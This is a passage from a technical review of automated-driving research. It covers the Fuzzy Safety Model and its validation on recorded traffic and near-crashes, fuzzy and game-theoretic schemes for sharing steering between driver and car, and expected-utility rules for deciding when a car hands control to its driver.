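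The competent and careful driver model may have been at a slight disadvantage in this study. The other car had to move a fixed 0.72 metres beyond the wandering zone before the modelled driver perceived the risk. The regulation's present text sets this distance as the car's sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 seconds, which equals 0.72 metres only at 1.8 m/s. When a car cuts in more slowly than that, the tested version reacts later than the regulation's version.

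The researchers also checked for needless braking, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes. The FSM braked in 15,782 of them, or 6.5%. RSS braked in 786, the competent and careful driver model in 3 and the cut-in rule in none. Mattas and colleagues point out that the FSM's braking was mostly mild. Its spread of braking strengths resembled that of the recorded drivers, who slowed at least once, for any reason, in 190,063 of the pairs. When RSS braked, it braked much harder than the FSM, which could surprise the traffic behind.

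Their FSM used a comfortable braking rate of 3 m/s² instead of the regulation's 4 m/s². This makes it more cautious, so in the example it would start to brake at 148 metres rather than 110. The regulation's version would therefore probably have a false alarm rate below 6.5%, but the study doesn't show how far below. The researchers didn't fit any of the parameters to the data because they considered the sample too small.

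The lower braking rate also helped the model in the simulations where the car ahead braked suddenly, none of which ended in a collision. Mattas and colleagues started each one at a distance where PFS was 0, which with their parameters is 112 metres at 30 m/s. The competent and careful driver also avoided every collision, starting from a gap of 2 seconds, or 60 metres at that speed.

In cut-outs at motorway speeds, the FSM, RSS and the competent and careful driver model all failed in a few cases. Anticipation doesn't help there, because the driver can't see the obstacle until the car ahead moves aside.

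### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Because everyday traffic contains few real emergencies, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both of the annex's models on 38 near-crashes. These came from a large American study that recorded volunteers' driving for up to three years. In each case, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked just in time.

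The researchers reconstructed the two cars' movements from video and radar. They removed the driver's braking, so that the car kept its speed, and used each model to control the car instead. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a collision.

| Result in 38 near-crashes | Competent and careful driver | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
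| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median timing against the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The three crashes count against a model meant to represent a competent driver, because ordinary people avoided all three. In each, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model takes the same time to react to a sudden swerve as to a slow drift, so it braked too late. None of the four cases in which it didn't brake led to a crash.

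The FSM had no crashes, but in five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human. In one, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the FSM may be "overly careful". They define the start of human braking as the moment the car slows by 0.2 m/s², which a driver can reach just by lifting off the accelerator, so the FSM often responded before the human had even begun to slow slightly.

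The sideways check explains much of this. It compares two times but sets no limit on how long either may be. When the other car is far ahead and the closing speed is low, the model's car needs many seconds to get past, so even a small drift is enough for the check to predict that the cars will meet. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car would reach the model's path. A limit of 4 seconds, for example, would rule out a response to the car drifting at 0.16 m/s, which would take 10 seconds to arrive.

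Whether the FSM brakes too early depends on how good the human drivers were. Two thirds of them were under 35, and the original study found near-crashes mainly by searching for harsh braking or swerving, so drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently would often be missing from the data. The preprint *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) argues that the sample is probably closer to average or worse drivers than to careful ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should brake earlier than they did. This could justify some of the FSM's early braking, but hardly its braking for a car two lanes away.

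Neither this experiment nor the one on German motorways included a real crash, so a model that braked for every car in sight would have passed both tests of crash avoidance. These tests can show that a model is too slow, as they did with the competent and careful driver model, but not that it prevents collisions no human could. Olleja and colleagues therefore recommend adding real crashes.

They give an example of the possible unfairness. A car in the next lane wobbles slightly, and the FSM slows down. Two seconds later the car swerves in, and the FSM avoids a crash because it has already slowed. A careful human would have ignored the wobble and crashed. An automated car that did the same would fail, even though it had driven as well as a careful human.

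### The JRC's position and later research

Mattas and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. The FSM sets a minimum level of safety, and a manufacturer can use any driving strategy that is at least as safe. An automated car may react in less than 0.75 seconds, so it can wait for clearer evidence of a cut-in and still avoid the collision. They also described their parameter values as open to discussion.

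This is a good defence of the FSM as a test, because an over-careful test makes approval harder but doesn't itself make any car brake. The defence is weaker if manufacturers copy the model to be sure of passing, since their cars would then brake for harmless wobbles. It also doesn't answer the criticism that the model misrepresents human drivers, which matters if a court or regulator uses the model to decide whether a person could have avoided a crash.

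The JRC has since used the model to grade tests by difficulty. In the 2022 study, a cut-in counted as difficult if CFS rose above 0.9, easy if PFS stayed below 0.85, and medium in between. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a test campaign on cut-ins and report that the FSM sorted the preventable ones effectively by difficulty. An inspector who can run only a few tests could use such grades to make sure some are hard. Grading also depends less on whether the model's timing matches a human driver's, since the grades only need to put the scenarios in the right order.

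Both of the annex's models can only brake, whereas a real driver might steer round the obstacle. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added evasive lane changes to one of the regulation's reference models and found that this made the benchmark more demanding, especially at large speed differences. This is as expected, because the distance needed for braking grows with the square of the closing speed, while a lane change takes roughly the same time at any speed. If a swerve takes 2 seconds, it needs less room than braking at 6 m/s² once the closing speed exceeds 24 m/s. But the next lane must be free, so whether a crash counts as preventable depends on more of the surrounding traffic.

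The choice of model also matters outside vehicle approval. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates simulated crashes to find weaknesses in self-driving software. A crash counts as the software's fault if a reference driver would have avoided it. On city streets, the software was at fault in 88.7% of the crashes under the FSM, the paper's main standard, 79.7% under the competent and careful driver model, and 97.1% under RSS. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of the crashes, so about a quarter were not its fault under at least one model.

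At roundabouts, the share under the FSM fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model that can only brake has fewer ways to resolve conflicts between cars on curved paths. *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles* makes a similar point about motorway merging, where neither of the annex's models applies, and proposes a separate reference driver for it.

The regulation has changed since the FSM was added. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) records a unanimous vote to amend the rules on lane changes and the system's status, but lists no changes to the braking models.

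### Slopes that somebody can check

The FSM and Narayanan's model both turn measurements into degrees of risk, but only the FSM's slopes have a physical meaning. Its PFS runs from the gap at which comfortable braking is enough to the gap at which maximum braking is barely enough. A critic who thinks 6 m/s² is too optimistic for maximum braking can measure what ordinary cars achieve on a wet road and recalculate the slope. No measurement could correct the 40 and 80 mph in Narayanan's speed curves in this way.

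The FSM also handles tailgating, which none of Narayanan's principles covered. If both cars are travelling at 90 mph, 5 metres apart, PFS is 1 and the model brakes at 4 m/s².

Physical units don't guarantee that the numbers are right, though. When one car follows another at 30 m/s, PFS falls to 0 only once the gap reaches 74.7 metres, or 2.5 seconds. At 60 metres, or 2 seconds, PFS is 0.37 and the FSM brakes at 1.5 m/s². In the regulation's other careful-driver model, that 2-second gap is normal. The two models define careful driving differently, and someone still has to choose between them.

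PFS is a degree of membership, not a probability, so a value of 0.52 doesn't measure how likely the car ahead is to make an emergency stop.

### What a takeover rule would still lack

The braking model brakes gently when PFS or CFS is slightly above 0, and it does not have to decide who drives. A car that used PFS or CFS to decide when to intervene would need a threshold, and false alarms would matter much more. If it took control whenever PFS rose above 0, it would override a driver who was keeping a 2-second gap on a motorway. It would also respond to many of the harmless cars in neighbouring lanes for which the FSM braked in the German recordings.

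CFS is a better basis for an intervention. In the example, it rises above 0 only at 20 metres, and the sideways check then requires a drift of more than 0.53 m/s. Unlike Narayanan's reasoners, CFS also distinguishes a driver who is already braking from one who isn't. At 18 metres, CFS is 0.48 if the driver hasn't braked. If the driver is braking at 3 m/s², the projected speed is lower and CFS is 0, so the car would leave the driver in control.

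The two metrics could provide separate tests for taking and returning control. Suppose the car intervenes when CFS rises above 0 and allows a hand-back only when PFS has returned to 0. In the example, it would intervene at 20 metres. Once both cars were doing 20 m/s, it would wait until the gap had grown to 40 metres. Small changes in distance could not switch control back and forth, and the difference between the two thresholds would adjust to the speed. Nobody has tested such a rule, and the driver would still need to confirm before the car returned control.

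Neither metric is suitable for timing a takeover request. At 20 metres, the example car is 2 seconds from a collision, and the drivers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues took about 3 seconds just to press the button for manual driving. PFS rises above 0 earlier, 11 seconds before the cars would meet in this example, but only 4.6 seconds before impact when a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s. The amount of notice would vary with the traffic, but it should depend on how long a person needs to take over.

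Both metrics also miss dangers that don't involve another vehicle ahead. A car drifting off an empty road has a PFS and a CFS of 0, although Narayanan's model would at least register the lane position. Both scores are also 0 when the lane markings vanish or a camera fails in light traffic. In these cases a person may have to take over within seconds, so the car needs a separate check on whether its software can go on driving.

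## Fuzzy rules that share control gradually

Steering force can vary smoothly, like the braking in the Fuzzy Safety Model. If the driver and an electric motor both turn the steering wheel, a fuzzy rule can set how hard the motor may push, so control doesn't have to pass from one to the other at a single moment. Engineers call this shared control, and the part of the software that divides authority between the driver and the motor is the arbitration system.

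### Overtaking with oncoming traffic

In their 2022 study of overtaking, Marcano and colleagues imagine a Level 2 car stuck behind a lorry doing 70 km/h (43 mph) on a two-way road. The car's sensors can't see past the lorry, so it won't overtake by itself. It shows a message asking the driver for help, and the driver may pull out. If an oncoming car then appears too close, a motor pushes the steering back.

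The arbitration system has three inputs:

| Input | What it measures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the centre of the right-hand lane | Right, Border, Left |
| Intention | How fast that distance is changing | Return, Stay, Away |
| Risk | Distance to the oncoming car | Far, Close |

The output is the largest torque, in newton metres (N m), that the motor may apply. It has three categories: Manual (none), Assistance (a gentle correction) and Override (enough to overpower the driver). The 18 rules reduce to four lines.

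| Position | Intention | Oncoming car far | Oncoming car close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | any | Assistance | Assistance |
| Border | Return or Stay | Assistance | Assistance |
| Border | Away | Manual | Override |
| Left | any | Manual | Override |

The published table labels its two rows for risk "Left" and "Right", which must be a mistake for "Close" and "Far". The rules cover every combination, so this system has no gap like the one in Narayanan's reasoners.

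Marcano and colleagues show their membership curves as graphs, so this example uses their rules with illustrative numbers. Suppose the car is 1.5 metres left of the lane centre and still moving left at 0.4 m/s, with an oncoming car 200 metres away. The position is fully Border. If Away rises from 0 to 1 between 0 and 0.5 m/s while Stay falls, the intention is 0.8 Away and 0.2 Stay. If Close falls from 1 at 150 metres to 0 at 350, the risk is 0.75 Close and 0.25 Far.

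Taking the lowest membership in each rule, Override fires at 0.75, Manual at 0.25 and Assistance at 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, let the three outputs be single torques of 6, 0 and 3 N m. The weighted average is

(0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 3) / (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.2) = 4.25 N m.

That is 71% of the motor's maximum in this example. A driver pulling out with 3 N m would feel the wheel turn back.

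| Oncoming car | Manual | Assistance | Override | Motor's limit | Against a driver pushing with 3 N m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 N m | the driver pulls out |
| 300 m | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.75 N m | the driver pulls out against resistance |
| 250 m | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 N m | neither wins |
| 200 m | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 4.25 N m | the car turns back |
| 150 m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.4 N m | the car turns back |

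The limit changes smoothly, as it should. But at 250 metres the two pushes cancel out while the car is near the centre line, which is the worst place for a stalemate. Torque can vary by degrees, but the car must either overtake or not. With one car travelling at 90 km/h and the oncoming car at 70 km/h, they approach each other at 44 metres a second, so the stalemate would be short.

The system adjusts this limit according to how much of the road its sensors can see. Otherwise it might treat an oncoming car hidden by the lorry as a distant one. A controller then calculates the steering torque that best balances following the planned path, comfort and effort, without exceeding the limit.

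### The simulator experiment

Thirteen people aged 23 to 64 drove for about ten minutes with each of two systems. The experimenters told them to cover as much distance as possible without an accident. On some attempts to overtake, no car was coming. On others, an oncoming car appeared far away, at a middle distance that left too little time to overtake, or so close that the driver had to abort at once.

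The comparison system was an ordinary Level 2 car. Its automated steering switched off when the driver applied more than 3 N m of torque to the wheel, and the driver pressed a button to switch it on again. In the shared-control car, the automated steering came back on automatically as the driver returned to the lane.

| Result | Level 2 | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from automated to manual steering | 0.3 s | 0.67 s |
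| Aborted attempts in which the car left its lane | almost 70% | 48% |
| Cars that ran wide when returning after overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Near misses (less than 0.5 s from a collision) | 7 | 1 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76.3 | 80 |

With shared control, the time to collision stayed above 1.5 seconds in about 97% of attempts, about 20 percentage points more often than with Level 2. The stronger steering corrections didn't seem to send cars off the other side of the road, which happened in 7% to 8% of aborted attempts with either system. The difference in usability was not statistically significant.

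These are large improvements in safety, but the experiment changed several things at once. The Level 2 car gave no help after the driver had pulled out, while the other car resisted dangerous attempts and switched its steering back on by itself. The results are therefore good evidence for resisting the driver in dangerous situations, but much weaker evidence for doing so gradually. A car that applied full torque whenever an oncoming vehicle came within a fixed distance might have done just as well, but the study didn't test one.

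Both crashes happened as drivers returned to their lane after failing to keep up their speed. The system shared control of only the steering, and Marcano and colleagues suggest adding control of speed.

The "gradual" change here also lasts only 0.67 seconds. That is enough to make the wheel move more smoothly, but drivers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues needed about seven seconds to take over. The people overtaking the lorry were already watching the road and had chosen to steer.

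### Whether risk should give the car more authority or less

In the overtaking system, the car's authority rises with the risk. In *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019) propose the same for cars that help a human driver avoid a collision. They argue that danger usually builds up gradually, but today's cars respond with a warning and then sudden emergency braking, which disturbs the driver.

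Liu and colleagues base the car's share partly on how long a driver could wait before braking if the vehicle ahead braked hard now. With the driver's speed *u*, the other vehicle's speed *v*, a gap *d* and braking at 7 m/s² for both, this time margin is

(*d* + *v*²/14 − *u*²/14) / *u*.

In their example, two drivers are each 10 metres behind another car. One is driving at 31 m/s behind a car doing 30 m/s, and the other at 6 m/s behind a car doing 5 m/s. The time to collision is 10 seconds in both cases, but the time margin is 0.18 seconds for the faster driver and 1.54 seconds for the slower one. In 75 dangerous situations recorded on real roads, half the drivers had started to brake by the time the margin fell to 0.5 seconds. The faster driver is therefore at the second of three risk levels, and the slower driver is at none of them. These thresholds come from how drivers behaved on real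 roads, but the researchers tested the gradual transfer only in simulation.

Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021) do the opposite in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, where fuzzy rules reduce the automation's authority as the risk rises. They treat risk as a sign that the automation is performing badly, for instance because of sun glare or a faulty steering actuator. The inputs are the risk of leaving the safe part of the road and the risk of hitting another vehicle, each with five levels.

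Either rule would be dangerous in the other's situation. The rules of Huang and colleagues would give more control to a driver who pulls out in front of an oncoming car. The overtaking system would resist a driver who is right if a faulty sensor reported an oncoming car that wasn't there. To divide control sensibly, a system needs to identify whether the driver or the automation is causing the risk, as well as how high the risk is.

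Huang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated driver, fitted to data from five people who each made 20 lane changes. When a steering fault developed over one second, the simulated driver compensated and the car stayed in its lane. But this driver responded with a lag of 0.2 seconds, which is plausible only for someone already steering attentively.

### Adding the driver's condition

The overtaking system has no input for the driver's condition, which Marcano and colleagues leave to future work. The team had already tried such an input in a different setting. *From the Concept of Being "the Boss"* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2021) describes fuzzy arbitration that can give the motor more authority when the driver is distracted. Five drivers repeatedly did a second task while driving in a simulator. Shared control balanced performance, safety and comfort better than manual driving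 or two conventional lane-assistance systems, but with only five drivers, this was no more than a first trial.

*Enhancing Driver Monitoring and Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Simić, Tanasijević and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules for Level 3 that estimate whether the driver is ready to take over. The inputs are the driver's health, awareness and cognitive load (the mental effort the driver is already making), and the criticality of the situation. One rule might read, "If health is good, awareness is average, cognitive load is high and criticality is low, readiness is high."

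With three levels for each of the four inputs, a complete table would need 81 such rules. Simić and colleagues therefore split it into a cascade of small fuzzy systems, each passing its output to the next. One rule rates the driver's internal state as high when health is good and awareness is average. Later rules combine this state with cognitive load and then with criticality. Three stages with two inputs each would need only 27 rules. But later stages receive only a summary of the earlier inputs, so they can't distinguish a slightly ill but alert driver from a healthy, inattentive one if both get the same intermediate score.

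The system uses different inputs depending on how urgent the situation is. In an emergency it relies mainly on the driver's health, and if the driver is impaired, the car keeps control and stops as quickly and safely as it can. For a motorway exit it also uses drowsiness and cognitive load, and in less critical situations it adds distraction and gaze. This order is questionable because drowsiness has less weight in an emergency, when a healthy but drowsy driver is least able to help.

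Simić and colleagues report only a design. The project has a driving simulator for trying out displays and warnings, but they give no test results for the fuzzy rules. They also concede that fuzzy logic is fast but poor at estimating how long a driver will take to react, which is a serious weakness for timing a takeover request. They have turned to machine learning for that estimate.

### Authority that depends on how well the car is steering

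*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) models a takeover as a game between the driver and the assistance system, which both apply torque to the same steering wheel. It uses no fuzzy rules. Each player steers to stay close to a path while limiting effort, taking the other's steering into account. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own steering.

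The method doesn't mix the two torques directly. It changes how much each player cares about being off the path. A player who hardly cares makes little effort, so the other does most of the steering. During the transition, the driver's share is

1 − min(0.5 + *k*₁ × sideways error + *k*₂ × heading error, 1),

where both errors count as positive. Suppose *k*₁ is 0.5 per metre and the car is pointing the right way. On the path, the driver's share is 0.5. At 0.4 metres off it is 0.3, and at a metre or more it is 0.

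Time determines only when the transition starts and ends. The driver's share of control is 0 before the transition, at most 0.5 during it, and 1 afterwards. Even a perfect driver goes from half the control to all of it in one step when the transition ends, which is odd for a method meant to prevent sudden changes.

Shehmar and colleagues tested these takeovers on models of drivers rather than on people, though they describe the tests as human-in-the-loop. Ten people first drove a simulator by themselves so that the researchers could fit a model of each person's steering. The researchers then ran the models through simulated lane changes at 120 km/h (75 mph), with a five-second transition. The alternatives included an immediate switch, equal sharing throughout, and shares that grew with time along a straight line or a curve.

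The adaptive method had the lowest total error, a score that combines deviation from the path, sideslip and steering. In a double lane change, equal sharing reduced the error by 10.64% compared with the immediate switch. Shehmar and colleagues report a further reduction of 14.44% for the adaptive method, but do not make clear whether they compare it with equal sharing or the immediate switch. In a single lane change, steering inputs for one driver's model ranged from −2.0 to 1.9 after an immediate switch and from −0.9 to 0.9 with the adaptive method.

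Some of this advantage comes from the setup, because the simulated driver had no help after the immediate switch, while the adaptive method kept at least half the authority with an assistance system that had the correct path. If a real car can steer through a lane change that well, there is less reason for it to hand over control. The method also measures the car's error rather than the driver's, so if the assistance keeps the car on the path while the driver sleeps, the driver's share of control stays at 0.5 and then rises to 1 when the time is up. Shehmar and colleagues plan to test real takeovers next.

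### Not knowing who is steering

When the driver and the car steer together, a driver who feels the wheel move may not know whether to follow or resist it. After a crash, the driver and investigators may be unable to tell whose steering caused it. A record of who was "in control" would not help because both were, so the car would have to log the driver's torque, the motor's torque and the motor's limit throughout.

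Defenders of shared control reply that sudden switches cause the same confusion. Marcano's team points to aviation, where crews have misunderstood who was responsible after a transfer of control. Sun and colleagues add that a driver's understanding of the situation is still changing rapidly in the first three seconds after an abrupt handover, when the driver has to stabilise the car. If the automation kept helping during those seconds, it could correct a bad first movement.

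An experiment at Delft University of Technology supports both sides. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 people overtook slower traffic in a simulator while the car controlled the speed and helped to steer. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Under shared control, the driver and the car could both apply torque throughout. Under traded control, the driver took over all of the steering by applying more than 0.2 N m of torque, and the automation started to return after a second below that level.

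Drivers with shared control reacted sooner than those with traded control, by 1.3 standard deviations, although the researchers detected the first reaction differently in the two modes. Drivers with shared control also stayed further from a collision, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers measured this the same way in both modes. The traded-control system gave no takeover request, so the study doesn't show that sharing control is better than handing it over with proper notice.

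One driver wrote afterwards that they felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel forced certain movements, and that it was unclear who was responsible when the car could have finished the manoeuvre alone. Another wrote that they felt less responsible under traded control because they were physically disengaged. Across all drivers, the more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Sharing control therefore doesn't remove the problem of responsibility, which seems to get worse when the car pushes hard against the driver.

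### Where a gradual transfer fits

Sharing control works best when the driver is awake with hands on the wheel, the automation still steers reliably, and both are aiming for the same path. A planned takeover before a motorway exit meets these conditions once the driver has looked up. Sharing also works well for a brief correction when the driver is drifting out of the lane. The UN regulation allows a limited form of shared control after a takeover, with steering corrections that fade out.

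Sharing control gradually can also help when automation is getting worse but hasn't failed, as in heavy rain, provided that the driver is already attentive. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from a complete failure, such as a loss of power, which they say requires an immediate handover. In that case, there is no automation left to share control with. If the driver isn't ready, a Level 3 car has to fall back on its minimum risk manoeuvre.

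A failed sensor may be worse than a loss of power, because the motor can keep steering the car towards the wrong path. If the other sensors can still locate the car, it should rely on those alone. If they can't, the car's share of the steering should drop to zero as soon as an attentive driver is holding the wheel, because a gradual reduction would prolong the bad steering.

A sleeping driver can't share control, so the car has to keep the whole task until the driver wakes. Steering torque is a poor way to tell whether a driver is asleep. A relaxed hand weighing half a kilogram on the side of the wheel, 18 centimetres from its centre, exerts about 0.9 N m, more than four times the torque that gave drivers full control in the Delft experiment.

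## Choosing who drives by expected utility

A car can only estimate the probability that its driver is ready, and it has to weigh that probability against the harm a wrong choice would cause. The usual method in decision analysis is to maximise expected utility. The designer gives each possible outcome a score, called its utility. For each option, the car multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

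Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) applied this method to Level 3 and Level 4 cars in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*. Their car can drive itself, let the driver drive, or enter an emergency mode in which it heads for a safe spot and stops as fast as it can. In their example, the car forecasts five seconds ahead, in ten half-second steps. This is only half the UN regulation's notice period, although they want the forecast to cover at least the driver's reaction time and a safety buffer.

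### Forecasts and early warnings

The car first forecasts whether it will still be inside its operational design domain. Take visibility as an example. One of the models treats the true visibility *F* as drifting at random and the sensor reading *G* as the true value plus an error:

*G*ₜ = *F*ₜ + *V*ₜ  and  *F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ.

Here *t* is the time step, *V* is the sensor's error and *W* is the change in visibility during one step. Suppose the system needs 100 metres of visibility and now has 130. The standard deviation is 6 metres for *W* and 8 metres for *V*. Ten steps ahead, the reading has a variance of 10 × 6² + 8² = 424, so its standard deviation is 20.6 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a reading below 100 metres is 7%. If visibility is now 115 metres instead, the chance is 23%.

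The car compares this chance with two thresholds. With thresholds of 5% and 20%, it gives an ordinary warning at a visibility of 130 metres and a critical one at 115 metres. It also warns the driver when it observes something very unlikely under its forecast, or when the driver is probably distracted or sleepy.

No sensor can measure the driver's state directly, so the car infers it in two stages:

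*p*(θ′ | *y*′, *D*) = ∫ *p*(θ′ | θ, *y*′) *p*(θ | *D*) dθ

*p*(θ′ | *D*′) ∝ *p*(*x*′ | θ′, *x*) × *p*(θ′ | *y*′, *D*).

θ is the driver's state now and θ′ the state one step later. *y*′ is the road at that later step, *x* and *x*′ are the readings from the driver-monitoring sensors, and *D* and *D*′ are all the data before and after the new readings. The first line predicts how the driver's state will change. The second corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to states that make the new reading likely. The sign ∝ means that the car then rescales the results to add up to 1.

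In the simulation, an aware driver on a clear road stays aware for another step with probability 0.85, and a distracted one becomes aware with probability 0.05. If the driver is 80% likely to be aware now, the car predicts a probability of 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.69 that the driver will be aware at the next step, and then counts the driver's blinks.

| Blinks in one step | Probability if aware | Probability if distracted | New chance that the driver is aware |
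|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

Two blinks are equally likely whether or not the driver is aware, so they leave the prediction unchanged. The prediction gets less certain with time. If a driver is 94% likely to be aware now, that probability falls to 48% after five more steps of clear road.

### How the car chooses a mode

The car scores a driving mode *d* by its expected utility:

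ψ(*d*) = ∬ *u*(*d*, *z*, *Y*, θ, *g*) *p*(*Y*, θ | *D*) d*Y* dθ.

In this formula, *Y* and θ are the sequences of road conditions and driver states over the forecast, *z* is the planned path, and *g* is the latest check on the operational design domain. The utility *u* can include safety, comfort, fuel and travel time. The integral averages *u* over every possible future, weighted by probability.

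While the car is driving itself, it applies three rules:

- If the chance of leaving the operational design domain is below the critical threshold, it keeps driving.
- If the chance is above the threshold and manual driving scores at least as well as automation, it sends a takeover request.
- If the chance is above the threshold and automation scores better, it starts an emergency stop.

The car therefore never scores the stop. It compares only automation and manual driving, and stops when the driver comes second.

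When a driver asks for automation near the system's limits and manual driving has the higher expected utility, the rules have the car warn the driver. If the driver ignores the warning, the car makes an emergency stop. Refusing the request would be safer, because the driver is already driving.

After a takeover, the car compares the driver's performance with its forecast. If a driver has done worse than expected in 2 of 8 takeovers, and the car initially treated every value of *q*, the chance of a poor performance, as equally likely, it now estimates *q* at (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.3. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest making the car more cautious with poor drivers by raising utilities, scaled from 0 to 1, to the power 1/*q*, but this makes it less cautious. With *q* at 0.3, a guaranteed outcome worth 0.7 drops to 0.30, while an even chance of 0 or 1 is still worth 0.5, so the car chooses the gamble.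 Their other version, based on the size of the shortfall, does make the car more cautious, but the simulation used neither version.

### A road of rocks and puddles

The simulated road is a single lane of cells, each of which is clear or contains a rock or a puddle. The car must stop for a rock and may skid in a puddle. It estimates how likely each kind of cell is to follow another by counting the cases it has seen, starting each count at one. If 20 clear cells were followed by 17 clear cells, 2 puddles and 1 rock, it estimates the chance of a puddle after the next clear cell as (2 + 1)/(20 + 3), or 13%.

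Crossing a cell earns between 0.1 and 0.5 points, depending on speed, with a bonus of 0.1 under automation. A skid deducts 10 points and a crash deducts 100. An aware driver sees rocks and puddles five cells ahead, while the automation detects rocks three cells ahead and puddles only one.

In 1,000 runs of 1,000 cells each, the car drove itself most of the time, but more than half the runs included a skid or a crash. Every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control, and Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute the crashes to human error rather than to the self-driving features. But the automation could hardly crash, because it never drove faster than three cells a step and reacted immediately. A distracted driver could drive at four cells a step, saw rocks only two cells ahead, and reacted a step late. The car had also handed control to these drivers or left it with them.

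Its thresholds made this more likely. When manual driving scored better, the car handed over control unless the driver was more than 90% likely to be distracted, but it took control back once that likelihood passed 75%. A driver who was 80% likely to be distracted could therefore get control and lose it at the next step. The car also scored each mode over five cells, although the driver might keep control for ten.

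In another experiment, Ríos Insua and colleagues made takeover requests rarer and had the car intervene when the chance that the driver was distracted reached 50%. Crashes and skids fell substantially and total utility rose, so the first version wasn't maximising utility over the journey, and the thresholds mattered as much as the utilities. They acknowledge that the thresholds are highly influential and suggest optimising them in future.

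They also varied how often puddles appeared. More puddles at first lowered the average utility, because the car requested help more often and distracted drivers spent more time in control. The average rose again beyond a certain point, because the car more often estimated that the driver would do worse and kept control.

### The break-even chance of readiness

The missing comparison between handing over and stopping needs only five numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the driver is ready, *r* the chance of a crash with a ready driver and *n* the chance with an unready one. *C* is the cost of a crash and *S* the cost of a stop. Handing over has an expected cost of

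*C* × [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*n*].

This equals *S* when

*p*\* = (*n* − *S*/*C*) / (*n* − *r*).

Handing over is better when the probability that the driver is ready exceeds *p*\*. Suppose a ready driver crashes once in 1,000 takeovers and an unready one once in 10. A crash is a loss of 1,000 units. A stop is a loss of 10, of which 5 are for the delay and 5 for a 1-in-200 chance that somebody hits the stationary car. Then *p*\* = (0.1 − 0.01)/(0.1 − 0.001) = 0.91, so the car should hand over only if the driver is at least 91% likely to be ready.

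Just below that threshold, about ten out of eleven stops are unnecessary because the driver was ready. Stopping is still the better choice, since one bad handover is as bad as ten unnecessary stops.

| Cost of a stop | Unready driver crashes in 2% of cases | In 10% | In 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 50 | always hand over | 0.51 | 0.84 |

The crash rate of ready drivers is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because such crashes are the rarest, but raising it from 0 to 2 in 1,000 moves the break-even point only from 0.90 to 0.92. That point depends far more on how bad the stop would be and on the crash rate of unready drivers. Both vary with the road, so a car beside an empty hard shoulder should require a higher probability that the driver is ready than one that would have to stop in a live lane.

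The same losses show what goes wrong when the car leaves stopping out of the options it scores. Handing over has an expected loss of 100 − 99*p* units, and the expected loss from staying automated depends on how badly the software is performing.

| Chance that the driver is ready | Stay automated | Hand over | Stop | Choice under the 2021 rules | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30 | 20.8 | 10 | hand over | stop |
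| 0.93 | 5 | 7.9 | 10 | stop | stay automated |

In the first row, handing control to the driver is better than relying on failing software, but stopping would halve the expected cost. In the second, the car's choice has the highest expected cost of the three. A regulator might still forbid the car to stay automated outside its operational design domain, in which case it should hand over. Scoring the emergency mode like the others would correct both mistakes.

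### When to ask the driver a question

When a car has too little evidence that its driver is ready, it can gather more. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." Feng argues that this is weak evidence, because the driver may have glanced up only to comply, and the answer may only express confidence in the car.

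Bayes' rule can show how much a driver's answer should change the car's estimate that the driver is ready. Suppose the driver is 70% likely to be ready, and that 95% of ready drivers and 40% of unready ones would say they are ready. A "yes" then raises the chance to only 85%, which is below the 91% break-even point for handing over. If the car instead asks which lane is open, and 90% of ready drivers but only 10% of unready ones get it right, a correct answer raises the chance to 95%, which is high enough to hand over.

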